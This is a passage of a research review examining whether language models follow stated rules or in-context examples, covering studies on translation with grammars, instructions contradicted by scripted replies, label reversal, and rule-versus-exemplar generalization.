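A 2026 study of Kalamang supports Aycock and colleagues. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen3 model to translate with a dictionary, parallel sentences and grammar passages in its prompt. They then repeated the training, leaving out one kind of material each time. For translation into Kalamang, leaving out the grammar lowered chrF, a version of the score that ignores whole words, by about 1.5 points. Leaving out the sentences lowered it by 7.3 points, and leaving out the dictionary lowered it by 8.4. However, each prompt contained only two grammar passages, which a program chose because their wording overlapped with the sentence, so they may often not have explained the grammar needed.

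In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger model, GPT-5.1, and it still translated poorly. They enciphered ten languages, including French, Hindi and Turkish, and asked it to translate whole paragraphs. They first gave it a word list, then added three example translations, dictionary forms of the words, grammatical labels and a summary of the language's syntax. Translation into English improved as they added material, but translation out of English hardly did. Even with everything in the prompt, an automatic error check gave the worst possible score to 88% of the translations into English and 99% of those out of it. They always added the grammar after the examples, so the study measures only how much grammar helps when the model already has examples.

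Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) tested whether GPT-5 could translate from rules alone in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*. They gave it a formal grammar that defined two invented languages side by side, including their vocabularies, but no example sentences. With the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, its translations were almost always exactly right. Accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew towards several thousand rules. Changing the word order of the target language made no significant difference. The most common errors were choosing the wrong word, inventing one or leaving one untranslated, so GPT-5's main difficulty with large grammars seems to have been keeping track of the vocabulary.

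With natural languages, a model also has to work out how the rules apply to a given sentence. In *Reasoning over Grammar*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models the rules relevant to each sentence of Xibe, spoken in China, or Chintang, spoken in Nepal. One prompt listed the rules, while the other built them into a step-by-step analysis of the sentence, with blanks for the model to fill in the meanings. The analysis improved most of the models' translations into English, by as much as 11.9 chrF points for Chintang.

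The analysis also identified what each ending marked and which words belonged together, although Pei and colleagues describe their two prompts as containing the same linguistic information. The improvement may therefore come from having part of the model's work already done. When Pei and colleagues trained models to write such analyses themselves, the models improved less and made many mistakes in the analyses. This fits Ryle's point about maxims, since the models had the right rules and still had trouble applying them to the case.

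### Corrections to worked mistakes

An explanation can also add nothing because the examples already show what it says. *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues, 2025; since retitled *No Need for Explanations*) tested seven models on four sets of maths problems. Each prompt contained eight problems, each with a wrong and a right solution, and some prompts also explained each mistake. The models had to solve new problems, correct wrong solutions or judge whether a solution was right. They did better without the explanations in 88% of the combinations of model, problem set and task. When they solved new problems, the average difference was 1.9 percentage points.

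One of the problems asks how many calories are in a box of four bags, with 20 cookies in each bag and 20 calories in each cookie. The wrong solution finds the 400 calories in a bag and divides by four. The right solution multiplies the 80 cookies by 20 to get 1,600. According to the explanation, the wrong solution should have multiplied by the number of bags, which a reader can see by comparing the two solutions.

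Each explanation concerned a single mistake and did not determine the answer to any other problem, so it was not a stated rule. Some models also had little room to improve. Llama 3 70B, for example, solved 91.8% to 93.3% of the easiest set of problems with every kind of prompt. Alazraki and colleagues call learning without the explanations "implicit", but the correct solutions in those prompts still set out every step in words.

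## When the examples contradict the rule

An experimenter can find out whether the rule or the examples produced a particular answer by making the two disagree. Comparing scores with and without each one shows only how much it contributes on average. Suppose a prompt states f(x) = 20x − 13 but shows the pairs (9, 158) and (4, 63), which fit 19x − 13. Asked for f(15), a model will answer 287 if it applies the formula and 272 if it goes by the pairs.

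An answer of 287 is good evidence of explicit use, because nothing else in the prompt leads to it. An answer of 272 is harder to interpret. The model may be unable to use the formula, or it may use the formula well when the prompt contains no examples. It may also have detected the conflict and treated the formula as misprinted. A test of the rule alone can exclude the first possibility, but telling the other two apart requires further evidence.

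### Opposition in experiments on people

Allen and Brooks used opposition when they drew animals that resembled members of the wrong category. The psychologist Larry Jacoby developed the method further in his work on memory, which Balota (2026) reviews in *Attention, memory and consciousness*. In a 1989 experiment, Jacoby and his colleagues had people read 40 names aloud, then told them that none of the names was famous. Later, the participants judged whether these and other names belonged to famous people.

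People who had given the list their full attention called the old names famous less often than new names of unknown people, because they remembered where they had read them. People who had listened for particular digits while reading called the old names famous more often than the new ones. The old names felt familiar, and these people apparently mistook that for fame. Familiarity and memory of the list led to opposite answers, so Jacoby could tell which one people had relied on.

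Jacoby later turned this idea into a way of measuring the two influences. Let R be the probability that a person recollects an item, and F the probability that it feels familiar. If the two are independent, the probability of answering "old" is

I = R + F − RF, when both lead to that answer
E = F(1 − R), when only familiarity does.

Subtracting gives R = I − E. Similarly, suppose a model gives the formula's answer 90% of the time when the pairs agree with the formula, and the pairs' answer 30% of the time when they contradict it. The estimate for the rule would be 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and the estimate for the examples would be 0.3 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75.

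Psychologists dispute the assumption of independence. It is even less safe for a language model, which processes the rule and the examples together and may treat both differently once they conflict. A simpler measure, which doesn't need this assumption, is how often a model's answers follow the rule and how often they follow the examples.

### Early conflicts

Early experiments often used examples that contradicted what a model had learned in training rather than a stated rule. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in their examples, so that a glowing film review was labelled "negative". They scored answers against the true labels, so a score below 50% meant that a model was following the reversed ones. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% with reversed labels. Small models given reversed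 labels scored close to chance or above it.

Training models to follow instructions made them less likely to follow examples with reversed labels. When the examples were reversed, Google's PaLM models scored as low as 31% against the original labels, but the instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below 50%. The same training made the models better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", but it strengthened their reliance on the ordinary meanings of labels even more than their ability to learn from examples.

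Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the experiment on small open models and included an instruction to classify each review as positive or negative. The reversed examples therefore contradicted the instruction as well as the models' training. After eight reversed examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the true label for 47.4% of the reviews in one set and the reversed label for 52.6%. Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot reverse their labels, but the paper's main measure would be zero for any model, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the reversed one. Accuracy also kept falling as the number of examples rose from one to eight, so more examples might have completed the reversal.

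An early conflict between instructions and examples arose by accident. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes a way to generate instructions automatically. For a rhyming task, four of the five best instructions told the model to repeat the word it was given, since every word rhymes with itself. When the researchers added examples of real rhymes, performance dropped significantly.

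*Inverse Scaling* (2023) includes a test of this conflict. The prompt asks for six symbols that alternate between A and B "but ending unexpectedly", and supplies the first five as A, B, A, B, A. The instruction requires another A, but the pattern suggests B. Every model did poorly. Newer models can do better if they reason first. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 improved on this task as it reasoned for longer.

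### An instruction and a script that breaks it

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, systematically varied the strength of the contrary examples. In their simplest test, a user tells the model to answer every question with "USA", then asks ordinary factual questions. The researchers write the model's first replies themselves, using "EU" each time. The model then answers one more question on its own, which shows whether it follows the instruction ("USA") or the pattern ("EU").

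Each model was tested with 12 different numbers of scripted replies, between 1 and 50. With 35 sets of questions for each number, every model had 420 trials in each condition. Five conditions required a fixed answer, such as "USA" or "The earth is round". Eight required a task, such as translating the question into Russian after scripted translations into French, or writing JavaScript after scripted Python. The instructions were simple enough that a model was unlikely to fail by misunderstanding them.

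On average, the 13 models followed the instruction in 27% of the trials with fixed answers and 43% of those with tasks. The table shows results for six of the models and the smallest number of scripted replies at which each followed the instruction half the time or less.

| Model | Fixed answers | Replies to reach half | Tasks | Replies to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
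| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Hermes-4 70B, without reasoning | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

With fixed answers, four models followed the instruction half the time or less after a single scripted reply, and nine did after three replies. Meta's Llama 3.3 still followed it 95% of the time after 50. General ability does not explain the difference, since scores on a test of graduate-level science did not predict which models would keep following the instruction. Camassa and Shiller do not know why the Llama models did so well.

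The averages depend on the conversation lengths the researchers chose. Half of the 12 lengths were eight replies or fewer, so a sample with more long conversations would have given lower figures. Longer conversations both contained more contrary examples and put more text between the instruction and the final question. A control with the same number of unrelated exchanges would show how much of the decline comes from distance alone.

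### Reasoning and varied answers

Two models were tested with and without reasoning. GPT-5.2 followed instructions for fixed answers 17% of the time without reasoning and 64% with it. (Its score without reasoning was 10% in the main results, so the 17% is comparable only with the 64%.) On tasks, reasoning raised its score from 57% to 92%. Hermes-4 rose from 2% to 68% with fixed answers and from 4% to 60% on tasks. Reasoning can therefore shift a model from following the examples to usually following the rule, with no change to its weights.

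A model's reasoning did not always determine its answer. In one trial, Hermes-4 wrote that the earlier "EU" replies were mistakes and that it should now say "USA", but then it answered "EU".

Most models also kept following the rule longer when it set a task than when it required a fixed answer. This could have been because tasks usually require engaging with the question, or because the replies vary from one question to the next. Camassa and Shiller separated these explanations with two further tests on three models. In one, which required engagement but only a one-word answer, the model had to classify each question as "science" or "humanities" after scripted replies that always said "economics". In the other, which required varied text but no engagement, the model had to ignore the question and write a few sentences about one topic, either animals or geography, after scripted replies about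 the other.

| Average following of the instruction | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer ("USA") | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| Classify the question | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Write facts, two versions | 40% and 42% | 79% and 94% | 51% and 73% |
| Original tasks | 38% | 57% | 70% |

For Gemma and GPT-5.2, varied text made a large difference and engagement made little. This may be because the circuits that copy patterns inside models easily copy repeated one-word answers. Llama showed the opposite effect. Camassa and Shiller attribute this to Llama already being close to the maximum in both follow-up tests, but 51% and 73% are well below the maximum. Only two models therefore support the finding. The varied answers were also longer than the fixed ones, so either variety or length could have made the difference. A test with single words that change from reply to reply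 could separate the two.

Post-training also affects how often a model follows the instruction. Camassa and Shiller tested OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, at three stages of its post-training. After training on model responses alone, it followed the instruction in 4% of trials of each kind. After further training on people's or models' preferences between responses, it did so in 11% of trials with fixed answers and 22% of trials with tasks. A final stage of reinforcement learning made no difference.

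### Trained habits as a third influence

The content of an instruction also affected how long models followed it. When the instruction was to say "I love being helpful" and the script contained "I hate being helpful", models followed the instruction 32% of the time. When the two sentences were swapped, they followed it 18% of the time. Models followed instructions to say that the earth is round 33% of the time, compared with 23% for instructions to say that it is flat.

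Claude Opus 4.6 accounts for much of this difference. It followed instructions that agreed with its training 87% of the time and instructions that went against its training 6% of the time. Llama 3.3 showed almost no difference. On tasks that asked a model to mention liking or disliking being helpful, the average difference was only four points, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 was 51 points better at following the instruction that went against its training than the one that agreed with it.

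In these conditions, the model's training also favors either the rule or the examples. If a model says "I love being helpful" when told to say the opposite, the scripted replies may not be the only cause. Camassa and Shiller always used at least one scripted reply, so their results do not show how often each instruction would fail without scripted replies.

*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) tested instructions that went against the models' habits, with no examples in the prompt. With reasoning off, five Qwen3.5 models were told to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, to report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or to give twice the answer to a sum. The researchers counted only the questions that a model answered correctly under normal instructions. If the model still gave the ordinary correct answer, it had failed to follow the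 new instruction.

| Parameters in the model | Failed to choose a wrong option (reading questions) | Failed to reverse the sentiment (film reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 96% | 94% |
| 2 billion | 98% | 84% |
| 4 billion | 81% | 37% |
| 9 billion | 25% | 50% |
| 27 billion | 4% | 9% |

The smallest model could answer 70% of the reading questions correctly, but it hardly ever gave a wrong answer when asked to, while the largest nearly always did. The figures in between are less clear. The 9-billion-parameter model chose the correct option 25% of the time, the same rate as random guessing, so its score does not by itself show that it was following the instruction. Its 50% on film reviews is an average of very different results from three wordings of the instruction. Size did not always help, since on one set of sums the largest model failed to double the answer 18% of the time, compared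 with 5% for the next largest.

Larger models also have trouble overriding some habits. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested models on instructions that go against common training conventions, such as offering ten pieces of advice without a list or paragraph breaks. On the English questions, a version of Qwen3 235B without reasoning scored 40%, a version with reasoning scored 54%, and OpenAI's o3 scored 76%. When asked to get a certain number of easy questions wrong, the two Qwen versions scored 22% and 58% respectively.

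Given these results, it is risky to assume that a model broke a rule because of the examples that came with it. An experimenter should first test the rule without examples, or choose answers, such as "USA" and "EU", that training does not clearly favour.

### What the models predicted

Camassa and Shiller also asked the models, just before the final question, to predict whether they would follow the instruction or the pattern. They did this only with fixed answers. The predictions were right 83.5% of the time, but the models followed the pattern in about 73% of these trials, so always predicting the pattern would have been nearly as accurate. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was right every time because it always predicted the pattern and always followed it.

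Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction in about 14% of trials, but it followed it in 93%. Its predictions were right only 21% of the time. GPT-5.2 was right 45% of the time, although it could have scored 67% by always predicting that it would follow the pattern. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 are better evidence of self-knowledge. It followed the instruction in 58% of trials, so always making the same prediction would have been right at most 58% of the time, and its predictions were right 82% of the time.

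The scripted replies may explain Llama's mistakes. A reader who did not know that a researcher had written those replies would expect "EU" in the next reply as well. Llama may have based its prediction on the conversation in the same way, but based its answer on the instruction.

Asking for a prediction also changed what some models did. GPT-5.2 then followed the instruction in 33% of trials, up from 10%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it in 14%, down from 41%. The question mentions both the instruction and the pattern, so it may make some models attend more to the instruction and others to the examples.

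### Whether the instruction has lapsed

A model may have a good reason to follow the pattern. The user asks for "USA", repeatedly receives "EU", and moves on to the next question without complaint. A sensible reader might conclude that the user no longer cares about the instruction, or never meant it. A model that makes this inference has understood the rule and inferred that it does not apply.

Some of Hermes-4's reasoning supports this interpretation. After 43 scripted translations into French, it wrote that the user "might have intended French" and that the request for Russian was probably a mistake, and then translated into French. In another trial, it decided that the assistant must be unable to say "I hate being helpful". These passages are illustrations that Camassa and Shiller chose, so they do not show how often models reason like this.

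A better test is to tell the model about the script. In one version, the user explained in advance that some replies would be scripted, that the scripting would eventually stop, and that the model should then take care to follow the instruction. If models had followed the pattern only because the instruction seemed to have lapsed, this explanation should have removed the problem. Six models took this test, with "USA" as the required answer.

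| Model | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 14% | 54% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 52% |

The explanation helped five models, but only GPT-5.2 came close to following the instruction every time. Its score without the explanation was so much higher here than in the main results that it was probably reasoning. The explanation also repeated and stressed the instruction, so the improvements are not clear evidence that the models had thought the instruction no longer applied.

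The fall in Llama's success rate is probably not due to chance, although Camassa and Shiller attribute it to chance because they ran only 15 trials at each length. A model that nearly always succeeds would very rarely fail about half of 15 trials, and Llama's figure is an average over several lengths, so it covers more trials than that. Llama may have taken the explanation to mean that it should go along with the script until someone told it to stop.

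Other results also suggest that the user seeming to have dropped the instruction is at most part of the explanation. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction far more often when the wrong replies were facts about animals than when they were "EU", although the user tolerated both equally. One ignored mistake is weak evidence that a user has changed their mind, but it was enough to make four models follow the pattern. If following the pattern were the sensible conclusion, reasoning should have made it more common, but in both models tested it became much less common with reasoning.

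Camassa and Shiller did not test people, who might also follow the pattern instead of the instruction. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) suggests that people, like models, may behave very differently after a single labelled example. A fairer test for both would have the user object to every scripted reply, so that nobody could reasonably think the instruction no longer applied.

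### One sentence against a definition

Examples can also affect how a model interprets a rule. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as if it were another, for example "letter" as "mouse". They then measured the probability the model gave each word as the ending of a sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray". They used 30 words, which make 870 ordered pairs. On average, the redefinition raised the probability of the substitute word ("letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the natural word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

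In other trials, they put another sentence between the redefinition and the unfinished sentence, without saying that the two were connected. The table illustrates the four combinations with shortened sentences.

| Redefinition | Sentence added | Effect on the expected word |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret "letter" as "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs | Almost none |
| Interpret "letter" as "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs | Preference changes from "letter" to "mouse" |
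| Interpret "mouse" as "letter" | The letter eats crumbs | Preference changes from "mouse" to "letter" |
| Interpret "mouse" as "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs | "Mouse" becomes less likely, with little change for "letter" |

Without a redefinition, the added sentences had very little effect, so the model was not simply repeating whichever word it had just seen. Repetition could still have contributed, because a redefinition makes both words plausible, and a slight bias toward the word just seen may then be enough to decide between them. Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge that their results cannot rule this out. They tested only one model, without reasoning, and the 870 pairs reuse the same few words and sentences.

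It is also doubtful that the added sentences made the model disobey. The instruction tells the model how to interpret the word "letter" when reading, but doesn't tell it to write "letter" when it means a mouse, so "mouse" was arguably the right ending for the sentence about the cat all along. On this view, the model first applied the redefinition too broadly, and "The mouse eats crumbs" corrected this. Goworek and Dubossarsky report the same general pattern with four other wordings, tested on 56 pairs. One of these told the model to change only how it interpreted the words, not how it used them. A better test would ask about interpretation directly, for example whether the letter in "The letter ran under the sofa" is an animal.

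## When the examples fit more than one rule

Suppose a prompt contains three examples and no rule. A red circle is a "yes", a blue circle is a "no" and a blue square is a "no". The model must label a red square. The examples fit the simple rule that red shapes are a "yes", which makes the red square a "yes". They also fit the narrower rule that only red circles are a "yes", which makes it a "no". A rule about shape alone does not fit, because the two circles have different labels.

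The red square shares its colour with the red circle and its shape with the blue square, and it has nothing in common with the blue circle. A model that judges by overall resemblance to earlier cases, giving colour and shape equal weight, should answer "yes" about half the time. The case therefore distinguishes this exemplar-based generalization from rule-based generalization, which relies on the one feature that determines the answer.

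Many results that look relevant do not show whether a model applied a rule or relied on similarity to known examples. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that turned the made-up adjective "friquish" into "friquishness", and attributes this to the word's similarity to known words such as "selfish". But a rule that adjectives ending in *-ish* take *-ness* would give the same answer.

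### Separating a favourite feature from a preference for rules

A model that calls the red square a "yes" may have learned the colour rule, or it may be more sensitive to colour than to shape. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) separated these possibilities in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* by training learners on three sets of examples. The table applies their design to the red square.

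| Condition | Examples | Colour rule | Overall resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Red circle yes, blue square no | Yes, but a shape rule fits equally well and says no | Split |
| Zero shot | Red circle yes, blue circle no | Yes | Yes |
| Partial exposure | Red circle yes, blue circle no, blue square no | Yes | Split |

They then calculated two quantities, counting an answer as accurate if it followed the feature that they had chosen to settle the label (here, colour):

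Feature bias = accuracy in cue conflict − 0.5
Exemplar bias = accuracy in zero shot − accuracy in partial exposure

Partial exposure differs from zero shot only in including the blue square. A learner that uses the colour rule already labels the blue square correctly, so seeing it should change nothing, and the exemplar bias is zero. A learner that judges by resemblance has now seen a square marked "no", so it is more likely to label the red square "no" too. If its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, its exemplar bias is 0.5.

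Dasgupta and colleagues tried this on film reviews with a small recurrent network, a type that preceded transformers. The label depended only on a review's sentiment, and the irrelevant feature was whether the review contained the word "film". In partial exposure, for example, the network saw negative reviews with and without the word but positive reviews only without it, and was then tested on positive reviews that contained it. The extra reviews in partial exposure lowered its accuracy to 30%, from 84% in zero shot, so its exemplar bias was 0.54.

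Part of that drop probably came from feature bias. The network scored only 20% in cue conflict, so "film" was much easier for it to learn than sentiment. The result was cleaner for photographs of faces, where image networks still had some exemplar bias across six pairs of features after an adjustment for how easy each feature was to learn. One network recognised 75% of blond men as men when its training included no blond women, but only 60% when it included them.

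### From the weights and from the prompt

These networks learned by changing their weights, but a language model can also learn from its prompt. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) asked whether a model generalizes the same way in both cases.

The researchers first trained small transformers on artificial items. Each item was two lists of 32 numbers, one for each feature, so neither feature was easier to learn. To test learning in the weights, they kept the labels fixed throughout training and left out one combination of features. To test learning from the prompt, they first trained the network on sequences with new, randomly assigned labels each time, so that it had to find the labels in the sequence. The network could do this equally well by rule or by resemblance. Then they put the partial-exposure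 examples in the prompt.

The network always labelled the missing combination by the rule when it had learned the examples in training, but when the examples were in the prompt, it split its choices evenly between the two labels supported by resemblance to those examples. The prompt also contained a third label, which the network did not choose, so it was not simply guessing.

The result for learning in the weights seems to conflict with the earlier one for film reviews and faces, where networks that learned in their weights had an exemplar bias. The networks were of different types, and the artificial items were much simpler than the reviews and faces. Either difference could explain the conflict, so the result doesn't establish that learning in the weights generally produces rules.

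Chan and colleagues next tested a language model with 70 billion parameters. The prompt labelled a red triangle and a red square "hib" and a blue square "fep", repeated these examples six times in mixed order, and asked for the label of a blue triangle. A rule based on colour gives "fep", but the other triangle was labelled "hib". Since a pretrained model may already favour one feature, they also tested it on a control prompt that left out the red square. They measured rule use by how much more often the model followed the predictive feature, here colour, with the first prompt (partial exposure) than with the control.

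The model favoured colour even in the control, but it relied more on either colour or shape when that feature was predictive. Its generalization was therefore partly rule-based. A model with 7 billion parameters was less rule-based, and one with 1 billion generalized almost purely by resemblance.

Chan and colleagues suggest that training on language leads models to apply rules, because a sentence's meaning often depends on a few features that combine in regular ways. To test this, they trained a small transformer on sequences in which the rule always gave the right answer for the missing combination, and it then applied rules to new sequences too. Training can therefore produce rule-based generalization from a prompt, but the experiment did not use language, and the 1-billion-parameter model did not become rule-based even though it was trained on text. Model size also seems to matter, although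 making the small transformers bigger did not help.

### Better answers near the examples

Colours and shapes either match or don't, but numbers can be closer or further apart. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) used this property in *MIRAGE* to test GPT-4o and other models of the time on rules for changing lists of digits. One rule turns [A, B, C] into [B + C, B + C, C], so [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. The models saw several examples and had to either state the rule or give the output for a new list.

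The models were usually better at giving the output than at stating the rule. With five examples of three-digit lists, GPT-4o stated the rule correctly 41% of the time and gave the right output 68% of the time. For Claude 3.5, the figures were 44% and 79%. Li and colleagues conclude that the models did not need the rule to answer, but stating the rule may be harder because it has to be right for every list, while an output has to be right for only one. They tried to show that the tasks were equally hard by corrupting one example, which reduced accuracy on both by about the same proportion. This shows that both tasks depend on the examples, but it does not show that they are equally hard.

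Another of their results is more convincing. GPT-4o gave the right output 76% of the time when it answered directly, but 56% of the time when it had to state a rule and then apply it. It stated the correct rule 46% of the time in both cases. Many of its direct answers must therefore have come from something better than the rule it would have stated.

Li and colleagues looked for that something in the distance between the new list and the examples. They defined distance as the largest difference at any position:

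d(x, t) = max |xₖ − tₖ|

Here xₖ and tₖ are the numbers at position k in the example and the new list. The distance between [3, 3, 7] and [3, 4, 7] is 1, because they differ only in the second position, by 1. An example was near if its distance from the new list was at most 1. It was partly near if only some of its numbers were within 1 of the corresponding numbers in the new list, and far if none were. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave the right output for lists of five digits.

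| Examples in the prompt | Three examples | Five examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 52% | 66% | 76% |
| All near | 78% | 84% | 86% |
| All partly near | 48% | 69% | 75% |
| All far | 46% | 49% | 61% |

Three near examples helped slightly more than eight random ones. A model that first worked out the rule should gain little from near examples, because they are all alike and so show less about how the rule works on other inputs. The benefit was also partly limited to nearby lists. When GPT-4o got a list right, its accuracy on other lists within a distance of 1 could exceed 90%, but its accuracy over the whole range of lists could be as low as about 50%.

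GPT-4o did more than copy, though. In one example, [3, 3, 7] becomes [10, 10, 7], but that output would be wrong for [3, 4, 7]. To answer correctly, the model had to account for how the output changes when the second number rises by 1, which is a small part of the rule. Even with only far examples, it got about half of the outputs right.

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, also found that models could get worse at inferring hidden rules when they reasoned first. The researchers attribute this to mistakes in dividing up the task, solving its parts and putting together the final answer.

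### Rules that fit but were not intended

Newer models often find a rule, but it may not be the one the experimenter intended. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave three reasoning models puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must make the same change to a new grid. The models also had to state their rule, and in the cases the researchers checked, the model's grid matched it more than 90% of the time.

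In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the number representing each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 took the least frequent colours, sorted them by number and chose the second, which happened to be right.

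With text input and access to programming tools, OpenAI's o3 solved 76% of the puzzles, while people solved 73%. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's, although the researchers could not classify another 19% of the human rules. People saw pictures, while the models received numbers in place of colours, and people might also have used rules about numbers if they had been given the same input.

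Both rules depend on specific features of the new case rather than its resemblance to an example, so in the terms of the red-square test, the models preferred the wrong features. Longer reasoning also helped here, raising o3's score on text without tools from 68% to 77%.

Beger and colleagues then replaced the digits with symbols such as "?" and "&" in puzzles from a related benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2. Its score fell by about 14 points in each of two runs, from 77% to 63% and from 81% to 67%. The model may have been using patterns in the digits, but digits may also be easier for it to process.

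One test case is often not enough to tell which rule a model has found, as Claude's lucky answer shows. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each of its 1,600 new puzzles three examples to learn from and ten test cases. The best of the eight openly available reasoning models tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test cases right, but each model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

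If a model had an independent 63% chance of getting each grid right, it would get all ten right on only about 1% of puzzles. The best result was far higher, which suggests that on some puzzles the model had found a rule that worked throughout. On the rest, it may have found a rule that fitted only some cases, or made a mistake in applying the right one, since a single wrong cell made a grid incorrect.

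### Examples that disagree with one another

So far all the examples in each prompt have been correct. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (March 2026), Jiao, Wang and Hu changed one example in each prompt to follow a different rule. In one task, models had to infer which arithmetic operation the examples used. In the other, they had to learn what made-up words meant, for example that "blimontar glemorax" is a red hat. The models could do neither task without examples.

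Changing one example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, and by as much as 58 on the arithmetic task. Accuracy fell even when seven of eight examples were correct, and the size of the drop depended on the changed example's position in the prompt.

The errors mostly followed the odd example. When an arithmetic answer went from right to wrong, the wrong answer matched the minority operation 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. Some matches would occur by chance because there are few basic operations. Even so, the models seem to be generalizing a rule from very little evidence rather than copying. Suppose seven examples use addition, one uses multiplication, and the question is about 6 and 2. A model that answers 12 has taken multiplication from one example and applied it to new numbers, despite the seven addition examples.

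Jiao and colleagues found signs of both operations in the models' internal activity before either became the likely answer. Disabling a few attention heads improved accuracy on the prompts with a changed example by up to a relative 11%. But all four models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and leading models may be much better at discounting an odd example.

A model may stop using the examples when they don't make sense together. *MatheMagic* (2025) tested models on arithmetic with altered rules. With 64 examples that followed one altered rule, Qwen2.5 14B went back to ordinary arithmetic in 14.5% of the cases where that was wrong, compared with 44.5% when the 64 examples followed no consistent rule. The model was therefore sensitive to whether the examples shared a rule, even when it could not work out the rule.

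### Whether rules and similarity are alternatives

Psychologists have long objected that rules and similarity are not exclusive, because a measure of similarity that counts only one feature behaves exactly like a rule. The red square shows why. Let w be the weight of colour and 1 − w the weight of shape, and let the similarity of two items be the total weight of the features they share. The red square then has a similarity of w to the red circle, 1 − w to the blue square and 0 to the blue circle. If the model answers "yes" in proportion to the similarity of the "yes" examples,

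P(yes) = w / (w + (1 − w) + 0) = w.

It answers "yes" half the time when the weights are equal, 90% of the time when the weight on colour is 0.9, and always when that weight is 1, as a model with the colour rule does.

Dasgupta and colleagues accept this, and treat rules and exemplars as two ends of a scale that depends on how many features a learner uses. In a simple test with points on a plane, they took a method that works entirely by similarity and varied how widely each example influenced its surroundings. Exemplar bias fell as that influence widened.

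The objection also shows that the two studies of partial exposure measured different things. A learner that only ever looks at colour has an exemplar bias of zero, so it looks perfectly rule-based by Dasgupta and colleagues' second measure alone. It shows no rule use by Chan and colleagues' measure, because it follows colour just as often in the control. Their measure detects whether the learner changes its weights when an example shows that shape doesn't matter. Changing weights in this way is closer to what people usually mean by working out a rule, and a learner with fixed weights cannot do it.

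Other tests for abstraction are easier to pass without abstracting. Jasper Jian and Christopher Manning reported in 2026 that GPT-2, an early language model, learned to distinguish verbs like "give" and "sell" from verbs of motion before it learned how verbs within each class differ. They took this as evidence that abstraction comes first. Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, simulated learners that kept a separate record for each verb and shared no information between verbs. The differences between classes appeared first in 70% of runs when each new observation changed a verb's record only a little, but differences between individual verbs appeared first in about 99% of runs when each observation changed it a lot.

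This happens because the test only requires the class difference to be larger than the differences within a class, but requires the differences within a class to reach a fixed size. A slow learner therefore meets the first condition sooner, even though it has stored only individual verbs.

Houghton and Kapatsinski go further and question whether the distinction makes sense for networks that spread what they learn over many shared numbers. Knowing how "give" behaves partly means knowing what it has in common with "sell", so the network may have no separate piece of knowledge about the class. This seems right about how such knowledge is stored, but it doesn't settle the behavioural question of whether irrelevant features still affect the answer after the examples have shown them to be irrelevant.

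Generalizing in a more rule-like way is not always better, either. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) points out that people depart from rules in many cases when they use language, so a model that learns from their speech and writing should too.

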